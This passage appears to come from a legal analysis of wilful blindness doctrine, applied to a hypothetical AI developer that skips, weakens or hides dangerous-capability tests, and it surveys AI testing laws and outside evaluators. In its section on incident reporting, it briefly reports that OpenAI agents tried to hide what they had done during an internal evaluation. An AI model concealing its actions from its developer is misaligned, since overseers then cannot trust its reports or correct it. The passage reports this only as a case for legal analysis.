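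The two courts disagree less than their results suggest. Neither would convict someone merely for not trying hard enough to learn the truth, and Bourke's worries were on tape, while there was little evidence of what Janis suspected. The courts differ more about when the judge should instruct the jury on deliberate ignorance. Posner thought the judge should not give the instruction if the only real dispute is whether the defendant knew or was innocent. Pooler thought the same suspicious facts can support a finding of actual knowledge or, failing that, of avoidance. In Chicago, Larkfield's lawyers would have a fair chance of keeping the instruction from the jury if an unrun test were the only evidence of avoidance. In New York, they would more likely have to persuade the jury that leaving the test undone was not deliberate avoidance.

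Some American courts used to require less. The Justice Department lists appeal decisions from the 1980s that let judges tell jurors they could infer knowledge from a deliberate refusal to take notice of a fact. The judge at Janis's trial told jurors they could infer knowledge from suspicion combined with "indifference to the truth", and Posner did not object to the wording. Since *Global-Tech*, indifference is plainly not enough, but a deliberate refusal might still be, because refusing is an act.

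### What Canadian courts ask

Canadian judges can find wilful blindness in a choice not to ask, without requiring any action. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Sansregret* (1985), a man had broken into his former girlfriend's home with a knife. She agreed to sex out of fear, and he claimed to have honestly believed that she consented. The court upheld his conviction for rape because he had been wilfully blind to the effect of his threats. Alexi's *recklessness and wilful blindness* quotes Justice McIntyre's definition, which covers anyone who realises that he ought to ask and "declines to make the inquiry because he does not wish to know the truth". The first part of that definition describes an omission, and the last part concerns motive, which is a separate dispute.

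The same court tightened its definition of wilful blindness in a case about a man who had helped the people who kidnapped, raped and murdered a 13-year-old girl. According to TheCourt.ca's *Prosecutorial Pragmatism in R. v. Briscoe* (2010), his statements to police indicated that he had not wanted to know what the ringleader planned. The trial judge acquitted him without considering wilful blindness. The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Briscoe* (2010) confirmed that he must face a new trial. Justice Charron wrote that the doctrine covers someone who sees the need for further inquiries "but deliberately chooses not to make those inquiries". She added that simply failing to inquire is not wilful blindness, though it may be evidence of recklessness or criminal negligence.

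Under this test, Larkfield could not defend itself by saying that it took no action. If its head of safety concluded that the new model needed a cyber evaluation and then decided against one, she saw the need and made a choice. If she was busy and never got to the question, she made no choice, and the Canadian result would be much the same as Posner's. The two approaches differ when a manager says no to a test and does nothing else. A Canadian court could treat that refusal alone as avoidance, while an American court would first have to decide whether saying no is a deliberate action.

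### Company rules against looking

A company can also decide in advance not to look. In American patent law, a company that infringes wilfully may have to pay up to triple damages, and it can more easily deny that it infringed on purpose if it has never read the patent. Stanford Law School quotes the lawyers Lemley and Tangri as saying that many potential infringers conclude that "ignorance is bliss". Some companies have therefore told their engineers not to read other people's patents.

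Courts have disagreed about whether a policy of not reviewing others' patents is wilful blindness. In *Motiva Patents, LLC v. Sony Corporation et al* (Eastern District of Texas, 2019), the patent owner Motiva sued HTC over the motion tracking in its Vive virtual-reality headset. Motiva alleged that HTC had a "policy or practice of not reviewing the patents of others" and had instructed employees to follow it. Judge Gilstrap held that this was enough for the claim to go ahead, relying on both the policy and the specific acts, such as the instructions to staff, by which HTC allegedly enforced it.

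Another court had reached the opposite result earlier that year. JMBM (2019) reports that VLSI, another patent owner, made a similar allegation against Intel, and that the judge found a policy forbidding employees to read outsiders' patents "insufficient to meet the test of willful blindness" but left VLSI free to try again. According to a later opinion of the District of Delaware, VLSI then proposed to add allegations that Intel monitored its competitors, knew that they might have patents on similar products, and had once tried to buy other patents from the previous owner of two of those in dispute. VLSI also alleged that Intel employees had admitted the policy was meant to avoid triple damages.

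Neither ruling carries much weight, because both judges were deciding only whether a complaint could proceed. They assumed the allegations were true and heard no evidence. RPX reports that Motiva dropped its case soon after the ruling and filed it again the next day, so the ruling did not lead to a trial. But the additions VLSI proposed show what its first complaint lacked. A rule against reading patents covers a huge number of them, most unrelated to the company's products. The rule may show avoidance in general, but a plaintiff needs further evidence to show that the company suspected a particular patent existed.

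An AI developer with a rule against testing for dangerous capabilities would find this defence harder to make, because it has only a few models and the rule keeps it from learning a specific fact about each. If Larkfield had adopted the rule years ago, when its models could barely write a working program, the rule would not show that anyone was trying to avoid an unwelcome fact about the new model. But if its managers reread the rule after the last model's near miss and decided to keep it, they made a new decision knowing about that near miss.

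The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers most US export controls, gives companies more practical advice in its *Know your customer guidance* on how to behave when a rule depends on what they know. BIS says a firm must inquire when the information that reaches it contains "red flags". The firm must also not "self-blind", which BIS explains as cutting off information that arrives in the normal course of business, for example by instructing its sales force to tell potential customers not to discuss certain matters. The guidance is advice about the knowledge standard. It does not change or interpret the regulations, so it does not create a further offence.

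The phrase "normal course of business" helps with the puzzle about omissions by supplying a baseline. Janis's usual drive did not take him past the house, so keeping to it was not avoidance, though a detour would have been. Macias's job did not require him to know where the money came from, and Posner thought it natural that he didn't ask. Larkfield, by contrast, ran a cyber evaluation on its last model, so leaving the new one untested departs from its own routine and begins to look like a detour. If it also switched off an automatic hacking test that its engineers run on every version during training, it would be cutting off information it would otherwise have received without anyone asking.

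A weakness of this approach is that it favors a developer that has never tested anything over one that tested carefully for years and then skipped a test. Laws and published commitments that call for testing can partly correct this, because they set a baseline that doesn't depend on the developer's own habits.

### The refused infection test

None of these defendants refused an actual test. A closer analogy comes from the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for England and Wales on people who infect their sexual partners with HIV or other serious infections. The usual charge is recklessly inflicting grievous bodily harm. In practice, prosecutors look for proof that the defendant knew he was infected, usually a positive test result.

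That could reward people for avoiding tests, so in exceptional cases the guidance lets prosecutors treat an untested person as having known about the infection. One example is a patient who did nothing after a doctor recognised clear symptoms and gave a preliminary diagnosis. The exception doesn't cover someone who has merely had several partners and never thought of taking a test, even if a sensible person would have taken one.

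Larkfield is in a similar position to the patient with symptoms. The old model's near miss and the security firm's letter correspond to the symptoms, and a safety team's recommendation to test would correspond to the doctor's advice. In both cases one party controls access to the test, and the people who may be harmed cannot run it themselves. The guidance also makes prosecution unlikely if the defendant took proper precautions throughout, whatever he knew. A developer does something similar when it gives an untested model the safeguards for a dangerous one.

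The analogy makes the case against a developer look stronger than it is in two ways. An HIV test is quick, cheap and very accurate, and a cyber evaluation may be none of these. The English offence also requires only recklessness, and the guidance describes the evidence prosecutors want before they bring a charge. A court might not accept the same evidence as proof of knowledge. On the other hand, a patient who refuses a test can cite his right to decide what happens to his own body, and a company has no comparable interest in leaving its software unexamined.

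### Different ways of not testing

The cases suggest a rough order for the ways a developer can fail to test, from least to most incriminating. If nobody at Larkfield ever thought of testing the new model, the company may have been negligent, perhaps badly so, but it did not avoid testing, because the avoidance element requires a decision. But Larkfield would have difficulty getting anyone to believe that nobody thought of it. It tested the last model, so its staff knew that such tests existed, and its release checklist probably has a line for the result.

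A rejected proposal is stronger evidence. Suppose an engineer writes to the release manager recommending a three-week cyber evaluation, and the manager turns it down. The exchange proves that the question came up and that the manager answered it, which nearly meets the Canadian test. In the United States, what the manager said would matter a good deal. "Not before the launch, we have no one free" is a refusal to spend time, while "Let's not go looking for trouble" is close to the reply that Posner imagined for Macias.

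Refusing outside testers is harder to classify. If Larkfield has already tested the model thoroughly, it loses little by turning away a second team, and it may have good reasons to keep outsiders away from an unreleased model. If it has done no testing and a competent outsider offers to do it for free, refusing is worse than rejecting an internal proposal, because Larkfield can't use cost as an excuse. A term in its customer contracts forbidding security researchers to report what they find would be worse still, and much like telling the sales force to stop customers from talking.

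When a developer simply doesn't run a test, the clearest case of deliberate avoidance is usually the cancellation of a test that was already scheduled. The company had judged the test worth running, found the staff and booked the computing time. This is the closest match to Posner's detour, because someone acted to block information that the company would otherwise have received. A cancellation looks worse if it comes the day after the security firm's letter than if it comes in the week that half the evaluation team resigned, when the loss of staff could easily explain it. Postponing the test until the week after release can have the same effect as cancelling it, because the managers still won't have the result when they decide whether to release.

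A company can also run a test designed to find nothing. Suppose Larkfield gave its previous model a hundred attempts at each stage of the simulated network, with standard hacking tools, but gives the new one a single attempt with no tools. The new model fails, and the managers have a clean report. This closely resembles what Pentalpha did with its patent lawyer. Making some inquiry is not a complete defence. In 2003 Ontario's Court of Appeal held that a man who had asked a question about suspected stolen property could still be wilfully blind, because he might have remained suspicious after hearing the answer.

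Weak elicitation often isn't deliberate, though. Testers disagree about how many attempts are enough, and a tired team may do a poor job without wanting any particular result. A prosecutor would need evidence that the test was rigged and not just done badly. A good place to start would be the settings used for the previous model, since it would be suspicious for a company to weaken its test just as its models get stronger. A message asking the testers to "keep it light this time" would also be evidence of rigging.

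The last possibility is that Larkfield runs a good test and the person who approves the release never sees the result. If she told the testers not to send it to her, this is about the clearest case of avoidance possible. Posner mentions a drug trafficker, Diaz, who sometimes pretended to be working under the hood of his car during the deal so that he could deny knowing about it. But if the testers hid the result without her knowledge, they deceived her, and she avoided nothing. In either case, somebody at Larkfield knows that the model is dangerous. Whether the company also knows depends on the rules of attribution, which determine whose knowledge counts as the company's. A prosecutor who could rely on the testers' knowledge might not need to prove wilful blindness.

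### Whether the test would have answered the question

Skipping a test is good evidence of avoidance only if the test could have told the developer something. Suppose that Larkfield's cyber evaluation correctly flags 80% of models that cross the threshold and wrongly flags 10% of those that do not. The head of safety starts at 69%, or odds of 20 to 9. A flag is eight times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one, so a bad result multiplies her odds by 8:

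20/9 × 8 = 160/9, or about 95%

A clean result comes from 20% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones, so it multiplies her odds by 2/9:

20/9 × 2/9 = 40/81, or about 33%

Of a hundred models that look as suspicious as this one, about 69 are dangerous and 31 are safe. The test flags 55 of the dangerous models and 3 of the safe ones. So 55 of the 58 models it flags are dangerous, but so are 14 of the 42 it clears.

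Either result would have mattered. At 95%, the head of safety could hardly have kept saying that she only suspected the danger. At 33%, she would no longer have believed that the danger was highly probable, and the company could have released the model with a much better answer to a charge of wilful blindness, though perhaps not to one of recklessness. A jury may reasonably ask why a developer would turn down a test like this, since doing so avoids bad news but also gives up about a 42% chance of clearing itself.

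Now suppose the only available test is poor, and flags 50% of dangerous models and 40% of safe ones. A bad result would raise her estimate from 69% to about 74%, and a clean one would lower it to about 65%. Someone who wanted to stay ignorant would gain almost nothing by skipping this test, and someone who wanted to know the answer might skip it as a waste of time. Since both would probably do the same thing, Larkfield's decision to skip it is very weak evidence of which kind of company it is.

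Bukkapatnam and Karuturi raised the problem that some tests are informative in only one direction. Such a test might flag 40% of dangerous models but just 1% of safe ones. A clean result would leave the head of safety about 57% confident that the model is dangerous, while a bad result would make her about 99% confident. If Larkfield's managers say they skipped this test because a pass would have meant little, they are right about the pass, but the test still had about a 28% chance of nearly confirming the danger. Wilful blindness is about avoiding confirmation, so a test's inability to prove a model safe only partly excuses not running it.

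The decision should be judged by the figures the managers believed when they made it. If they thought the test was excellent and cancelled it because they feared the result, they were avoiding the truth, even if an expert later shows that the test was useless, but if they honestly thought it was useless, they were not avoiding the truth, even if they were wrong about the test. Having only a bad test is also a weak excuse for a company that turned down a good one. Larkfield already has a simulated network that measured its last model well enough to show a near miss, so it would have to explain why the same network would not work for the new one.

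To show that an inquiry would have worked, prosecutors in Bourke's case called witnesses who had made one. Pooler allowed this because Bourke had access to the same sources as the witnesses. An AI case could go the same way. If an outside tester used Larkfield's model to break into a defended network in the week after release, with methods that had been available to Larkfield all along, the company would find it hard to argue that a test would have shown nothing. If the tester needed six months and a technique invented after release, the same result would be very weak evidence of what Larkfield had avoided learning.

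## Laws and published commitments that call for testing

Macias's job did not require him to ask where the cartel's money came from, which helped him on appeal. His failure to ask would have looked much worse if a law had required him to record the source of every payment. An AI developer is in that worse position if it skips a capability evaluation that a law or its own published policy calls for.

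Failing to run the test is then itself a breach, and a regulator can often punish it without proving what anyone at the company suspected. The breach also helps a prosecutor in a later case that depends on knowledge. If Larkfield's managers knew that a cyber evaluation was due and released the model without one, they can hardly say that the question never came up or that they didn't normally test. That is good evidence of deliberate avoidance, although companies also miss deadlines through disorganization.

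A breach proves much less about whether the managers suspected danger. Most of these duties depend on how much computing power went into a model or how much money the company makes, not on signs of danger, so Larkfield would have to run the same test on a model its staff thought harmless. The prosecutor would still need evidence such as the old model's near miss or the security firm's letter to show that the managers thought the new model very probably crossed the threshold.

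### Which rules require a test

Four sets of rules cover large AI developers as of early December 2026, though New York's has not yet taken effect.

| Rule | Who it covers | Must the developer test? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Yes, and it must document adversarial testing | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
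| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ training operations, with most duties only for those with revenue over $500 million | Only as far as its own published framework says, but it must publish summaries of its assessments | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same developers, if their models have a link to New York | As in California | $1 million per violation, possibly more for repeat violations |
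| White House Accord | Six companies that signed it | It must "monitor" capabilities, but the Accord names no test | None |

Only the EU AI Act plainly requires testing. Under *Article 55*, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Act presumes a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must also notify the European Commission that it has such a model, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. After sending that notice, the developer could not credibly claim to have been unaware of its duty to test.

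The code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 supplies much of the detail missing from Article 55, including which abilities to test. Its safety chapter names cyberattacks among four risks that signatories must assess before they put a model on the market. The chapter calls for elicitation strong enough to avoid understating what the model can do, so Larkfield could not satisfy it with a single attempt and no hacking tools. It also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is no more capable than one already shown to be safe or the company has searched and found nobody qualified. Larkfield could choose not to sign the code, but like any developer that doesn't sign, it would have to show the Commission another adequate way of complying with Article 55.

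The Commission gained the power to impose fines on 2 August 2026, according to RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance website. Article 101 of the Act allows fines for negligent as well as intentional breaches, so the Commission would not have to show that Larkfield suspected anything. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release, so a developer that keeps a powerful model for its own researchers may not have to test it under Article 55.

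*California SB 53 September 2025*, AGORA's archived copy of the statute, requires a large developer to publish and follow its own framework, which must describe, among other things, how it assesses whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. By the time it releases a model, the developer must also publish summaries of the assessments it made under the framework, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

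A framework that described no way of assessing models would probably not satisfy the statute, but the statute does not specify which tests a framework must include. If Larkfield's framework commits it to a cyber evaluation of every new model, skipping one breaks the law. If the framework requires staff only to consider cyber risk where appropriate, Larkfield may be able to skip the test and still comply.

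The law also counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack qualifies only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. Larkfield set a lower threshold, a break-in to a single company's network. Larkfield's lawyers could argue that a promise to test for that lesser danger is not part of the framework that California enforces.

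A California Legislature analysis confirms that the $1 million penalty applies to a developer that fails to follow its own framework. Lawmakers had cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a later California Assembly analysis. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that these duties cover, takes in about $1.4 million a day, so one penalty would cost it less than a day's revenue. A three-week test that delayed a launch could easily cost more. But a manager who made that calculation in an email and then skipped the test would have put a reason for avoiding it in writing. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that SB 53 does not make developers liable for what customers later do with their models, but a prosecutor relying on another law could still use the email.

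New York will soon impose similar duties. The law firm Davis Polk reports that the RAISE Act will require large developers to implement, publish and follow frameworks from 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* adds that the act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, so it could cover developers based elsewhere. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the governor signed the first version in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and that the amended act closely follows California's.

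The penalties under New York's RAISE Act are less certain than the duty to describe tests. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives a cap of $1 million per violation, but Cooley lists penalties among New York's additions to the Californian model, and in December 2025 the governor's office had announced penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The regulator may be a bigger difference from California than the penalties. New York's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to make rules under the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department might use that power to specify what a framework must contain, which could bring the duty to describe tests closer to a duty to run them.

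The White House Accord is a two-page set of promises that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the main passages. Each company is to have internal controls that "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of its models during training and deployment, including in cybersecurity. An internal team is to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator is to assess them, and a committee of independent directors is to oversee the whole arrangement.

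The Accord specifies no test and does not require results before release, though a company would find it hard to monitor hacking ability without ever testing for it. The outside auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and could truthfully report that they all worked even if they did not include a cyber evaluation.

Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the signatories later agreed that each company has until 31 December 2026 to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold the board committee's first meeting by the same date. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory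 requirements, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Congress may go further with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would introduce transparency reports, incident reports and independent audits, according to Slabe.

Voluntary promises can still matter in court. American judges decide negligence cases by asking what was reasonable, and Kierans and colleagues argue that published standards help to define this even when no law imposes them. Common practice is not a complete defence. In a 1932 case they describe, a court found a tugboat owner at fault for having no working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. A plaintiff could cite the Accord as evidence of what was reasonable, even against Larkfield, which never signed it. The Accord and the separate duty to test in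 product liability law would both help to prove negligence, but neither shows that Larkfield's managers suspected anything.

### When a company breaks or withdraws its own promise

A published safety policy can be better evidence than a statute, because the company wrote it. Larkfield's policy includes a cyberattack threshold, so its managers can't easily say they thought it unimportant whether a model reached it. A company that skips an evaluation its policy promises may also mislead customers, and a state could then sue under the kind of consumer law that Florida is using against OpenAI.

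The wording of the promise affects what a breach can prove. If the policy calls for a cyber evaluation of any model trained with twice the computing power of the last one, skipping the test shows little more than that Larkfield broke its word, because the rule applies automatically. The policy might instead call for the test whenever staff have reason to believe that a model may be near the threshold. If a manager noted in the release file that this condition applied and then released the model untested, the note would help to prove suspicion as well as avoidance. It would not be conclusive, because "may be near" is a weaker belief than "very probably over".

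Keeping every promise is not a complete defence either. Kierans and colleagues cite research by Juraku and Sugawara, who found a pattern of "strategic overlooking" in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, in which uncomfortable safety problems persisted despite formal compliance. An AI developer could do something similar by running every test on its list but leaving out the one whose result it fears. This might not breach any California law. But if the managers drew up the list with the near miss in mind, a court could still treat the omission as avoidance.

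A company can also withdraw a commitment to test before having to meet it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, originally covered persuasion, meaning a model's ability to change what people believe or do. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion and said it would address the risk through its usage rules and by investigating misuse. After that, the framework no longer required OpenAI to test a model for persuasion before releasing it.

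OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its framework is some evidence of one element, avoidance, since it was a decision not to look in a particular way, but almost none of the other, suspicion. A hostile lawyer would point out that OpenAI had already rated several models "medium" for persuasion, the highest rating at which the old framework allowed release. But medium was a wide band, and GPT-4o had only just reached it. That rating alone doesn't show that OpenAI thought its next model would very probably be too persuasive to release. OpenAI also announced and explained the change, which people trying to avoid learning a fact don't usually do.

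The change did not end all of OpenAI's commitments to test, because the company signed the EU code of practice, which lists harmful manipulation as one of its four risks. California's SB 53 has since required large developers that make a material change to their frameworks to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If Larkfield dropped cyberattacks from its framework a month after the last model's near miss, its managers would have to publish a reason. If they gave a different reason in emails, those emails would be useful to a prosecutor, and the published reason might itself be an unlawful false statement.

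### Outside evaluators who can publish

Larkfield's managers can stay ignorant fairly easily if every test of the model needs their approval. Two real developers gave up some of that control in autumn 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations also publish independently, although each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

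Suppose Larkfield had evaluators like these in its office. If they ran the cyber evaluation and sent the managers the result, the managers would have actual knowledge. To avoid learning the result, the managers would have to stop the test, take away the evaluators' access or refuse to read the report. Any of these would be a deliberate action of the kind that Alito required in *Global-Tech*. The evaluators could also publish what the managers had done, so a prosecutor would not have to find it in the company's emails.

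How much difference this makes depends on the agreement. If Larkfield had limited its evaluators to studying how reliably the model follows instructions, the evaluators would have no right to test it on a simulated network. Choosing such a narrow scope just after a near miss would look suspicious, but having agreed to it years earlier would not. Delays also matter, because a report that reaches the managers a month after the launch cannot show what they knew on launch day. It does mean that they know the result if they keep selling the model after that.

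An outside evaluator can also be wrong, or test for the wrong danger. A clean report from METR would give Larkfield's managers good reason to stop suspecting the model, provided the evaluators had enough time and access to find the problem and the managers had not withheld the old model's results or the better hacking tools.

### Whether penalties for false statements encourage silence

SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. Critics could object that this makes silence the safest response. An executive who would once have speculated in an interview about the next model's hacking ability now has a legal reason to decline the question. That reason is strongest when most people disagree with her, because opponents can then easily call her statement false. The law could also discourage testing, because a developer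 must describe each result accurately and has less to get wrong if it has no results.

SB 53 reduces this incentive by requiring large developers to publish their frameworks and, for each new model, summaries of their risk assessments. If Larkfield skipped the cyber evaluation, a reader could notice the omission by comparing the new report with the framework and the last model's report. Larkfield could hide the omission only by making a false statement that it had run the test.

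The ban also exempts good-faith statements that are reasonable under the circumstances, which the California Assembly analysis lists among the bill's late changes. A developer that tests carefully and reports a mistaken conclusion should therefore be exempt, but one that claims without testing that its model cannot break into a defended network would struggle to show that the claim was reasonable. The ban thus gives companies that want to reassure their customers a reason to test their models first.

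The reply does not cover interviews and blog posts, which remain voluntary. Executives can still go quiet there, and the public may lose the frankest warnings. Compulsory incident reporting also leaves out a good deal. Slabe cites a July 2026 Lawfare analysis by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, which concluded that the new state AI laws arguably did not require a report of the attack on Hugging Face.

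California's definition of a critical safety incident has four categories, three of which require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. Nobody reported anything of that kind in July. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, but only if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI's agents tried to hide what they had done, but this was during an internal evaluation, and lawyers could argue about what that evaluation was designed to provoke.

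In October 2026, the White House task force on AI told developers to report incidents, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Even if a developer lawfully kept such an incident to itself, its managers would still know what the incident had shown them about the model.

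## Whether the reason for staying ignorant matters

Larkfield's managers may have skipped the cyber evaluation because they had nobody to run it, because they thought the test itself was dangerous, or because a lawyer had warned that a bad result would count as legal notice. If the managers strongly suspected that the model was dangerous and deliberately avoided confirming it, some American courts would not ask for their real reason. Other courts add a motive requirement, so the prosecutor must also prove that the defendant stayed ignorant in order to have a defence.

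### Carmen Heredia's drive to Tucson

The leading decision against a motive requirement is the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Heredia* (2007). Border Patrol agents stopped Carmen Heredia at a checkpoint as she drove from Nogales to Tucson, Arizona, with her mother, an aunt and her two children. One agent noticed a very strong smell of perfume. Another searched the trunk and found 349.2 pounds of marijuana among dryer sheets, apparently put there to mask its smell.

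Heredia said she took a bus to Nogales with her mother, who had a dentist's appointment, and borrowed a car from another aunt, Belia, for the trip home. Before they left, she noticed a detergent smell and asked about it. Belia said she had spilled fabric softener a few days earlier, but Heredia didn't believe her. On the road, her mother was visibly nervous and carrying a lot of cash, although she had no job. Heredia admitted suspecting drugs, but said she did so only after passing the last exit before the checkpoint, when she thought it was too dangerous to pull over and look.

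The trial judge told the jury about the suspicion and avoidance elements but not about motive, and the jury convicted Heredia. An appeal panel reversed the conviction in 2005 because of that instruction, according to FindLaw's *US v. Heredia* (2005). Fifteen judges then reheard the case and upheld the conviction by eleven votes to four.

Heredia argued that without a motive requirement, juries would convict people who fail to look because looking is unsafe or impractical. Judge Kozinski, writing for the majority, replied that the word "deliberately" already protects them, because a decision influenced by coercion, an emergency or a "lack of meaningful choice" is not deliberate. The trial judge could have told the jury to acquit Heredia if safety was her real reason for not looking, but she had not asked him to. The jury was also free to disbelieve her about when she became suspicious, and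 to find that it was when Belia told her the story about the fabric softener.

Kozinski refused to go further and excuse everyone with an innocent motive. In his view, the doctrine applies to people who have enough information to count as knowing a fact, and their reason for not confirming it doesn't change how much information they have.

Judge Kleinfeld agreed that the conviction should stand but thought this reasoning was wrong and contradictory. He asked why an emergency should matter if innocent motives don't. One possible answer is that a driver in an emergency has no real choice, while a person with a kindly motive does. But that distinction would still treat many innocent people as guilty. Kleinfeld imagined a man driving his mother, "a child of the sixties", to a Thanksgiving weekend. He suspects that she has marijuana in her suitcase but doesn't search her clothes, for a reason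 that has nothing to do with criminal liability. Kleinfeld also pointed out that Heredia's key would not open the trunk, which government agents had to force open with a screwdriver.

Kleinfeld also objected on the basis of the law of evidence. If prosecutors had charged Belia and called Heredia as a witness, the judge would not have let Heredia testify that there was marijuana in the car, because she only suspected it. Kleinfeld found it troubling that she could still be guilty of a crime that requires knowledge. He voted to uphold the conviction anyway, because her lawyer had not objected to the wording at trial and because there was evidence that she had stayed ignorant to avoid responsibility. For example, she knew there was a checkpoint ahead and never asked her mother or aunt whether there were drugs in the car.

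The judges also disagreed about whether the majority's ruling made FedEx a felon. Kleinfeld feared that it did. He said that the company must realise it sometimes carries drugs, and that it leaves packages unopened to save time and money and to avoid offending customers. Kozinski answered that a few bad packages among tens of thousands do not make it highly probable that any particular one contains drugs. He thought FedEx could properly be liable if it failed to investigate a package that leaked white powder.

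Larkfield's new model is much more like the leaking package, because the near miss and the better code are warnings about this one product. A company that hosted thousands of small customised models and assumed that a few could probably hack would be more like FedEx in its ordinary business.

### Where the motive requirement came from

Kozinski traced the requirement in his own court to a 1977 dissent by Anthony Kennedy, who had also dissented in *Jewell* the year before. In *United States v. Murrieta-Bejarano*, Kennedy wrote that a judge should not mention deliberate ignorance to the jury unless the evidence could show that the defendant had "purposely contrived" to avoid the facts in order to have a defence if arrested. Kozinski thought Kennedy's main concern was that this defendant had not avoided anything. Later Ninth Circuit decisions nevertheless repeated the phrase, usually citing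 the dissent and offering little other justification.

The idea is older than that, though. The English scholar Glanville Williams, in a passage the *Jewell* majority quoted, had limited wilful blindness to a person who avoids final confirmation because he wants to be able to deny knowledge. Kleinfeld relied on this passage, and it makes the requirement look less like an accident of citation than Kozinski suggested.

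After the 2005 decision in Heredia's favour, the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction gained a motive element. The 2007 ruling made that element unnecessary, and the current version omits it. In *Equal Culpability and the Scope of the Willful Ignorance Doctrine* (2017), the legal philosopher Alexander Sarch lists decisions from the Second, Third, Sixth and Seventh Circuits that also require no particular motive, and decisions from the Eighth, Tenth and Eleventh Circuits that do require one.

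Those last three decisions date from 2000 to 2003, and motive was not one of the two elements that Justice Alito set out in *Global-Tech* in 2011. If prosecutors charged Larkfield in Atlanta, which is in the Eleventh Circuit, its lawyers would cite the older decision and prosecutors would respond with *Global-Tech*. Even in San Francisco, where the Ninth Circuit's rule applies, evidence of a bad motive would help prove that Larkfield's avoidance was deliberate.

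A court could also take a middle position and require that the defendant wanted to be ignorant, for whatever reason. The Canadian definition in *Sansregret*, which refers to a person who "does not wish to know the truth", reads that way. If Larkfield skipped the test only because it had no staff, its managers might have welcomed the result, and their ignorance was a side effect of saving time. But if they cancelled the test because of the lawyer's warning, they did so in order to stay ignorant.

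### Whether wilful blindness is as bad as knowledge

Courts usually justify the doctrine by saying that a wilfully blind person is as culpable as one who knows. If that is only sometimes true, a motive requirement might pick out the cases in which it is. Husak and Callender, in *Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis* (1994), complained that lawyers often assert this equality but seldom defend it. They thought it wiser to suspend judgment because nobody had an adequate theory for measuring culpability. They expected some wilfully blind people to be as culpable as those who know, some less culpable and a few more.

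They insisted that wilful blindness is often not knowledge. In their example, Smith and Jones each believe, on the same evidence, that a gem is a diamond. Smith has no way to check. Jones owns a ruby, knows that only a diamond will scratch it, and decides not to try because he doesn't want to know. His decision gives him no more evidence than Smith has, so if Smith doesn't know that the gem is a diamond, neither does Jones. Courts therefore need some other reason to treat Jones as if he knew.

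Husak and Callender thought that even if a deliberately ignorant defendant is as culpable as one who knows, a court should not convict him under a statute that requires knowledge. An assassin who shoots and misses may be as wicked as one who hits, but no court can convict him of murder, because the statute requires a death. Their argument is against the whole doctrine of deliberate ignorance, not only its use on AI developers, and American courts have not accepted it.

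Their own definition of wilful ignorance is narrow. The person must have good grounds for suspicion, fail to use reliable, quick and ordinary means of learning the truth, and want to stay ignorant to escape blame or liability if caught. Only the version of Larkfield that listened to its lawyer meets the last condition. Even that version could argue that a three-week evaluation is not quick, but it would struggle to deny that the test is ordinary, since it ran the same one on its last model.

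Husak and Callender also thought that many wilfully blind defendants deserve leniency because they are couriers with a small part in someone else's crime. Husak and Callender could barely imagine a drug producer not knowing what he was making, but an AI developer can be unaware of what its model can do, because a model's abilities emerge in training. Larkfield would be the producer, which weakens its claim to leniency, though its part in a customer's particular break-in might still be small.

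Sarch thinks the motive requirement picks out the wrong people. He cites a 1999 ruling that considered an employer who is virtually certain that harm is coming but looks the other way to keep the job going, and a 2013 tax fraud ruling against someone who stayed ignorant to win and keep clients. People like these want money rather than a legal defence, and they can seem just as bad. The same is true of a Larkfield manager who skips the test because a bad result would delay a profitable launch.

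### What the ignorant person would have done

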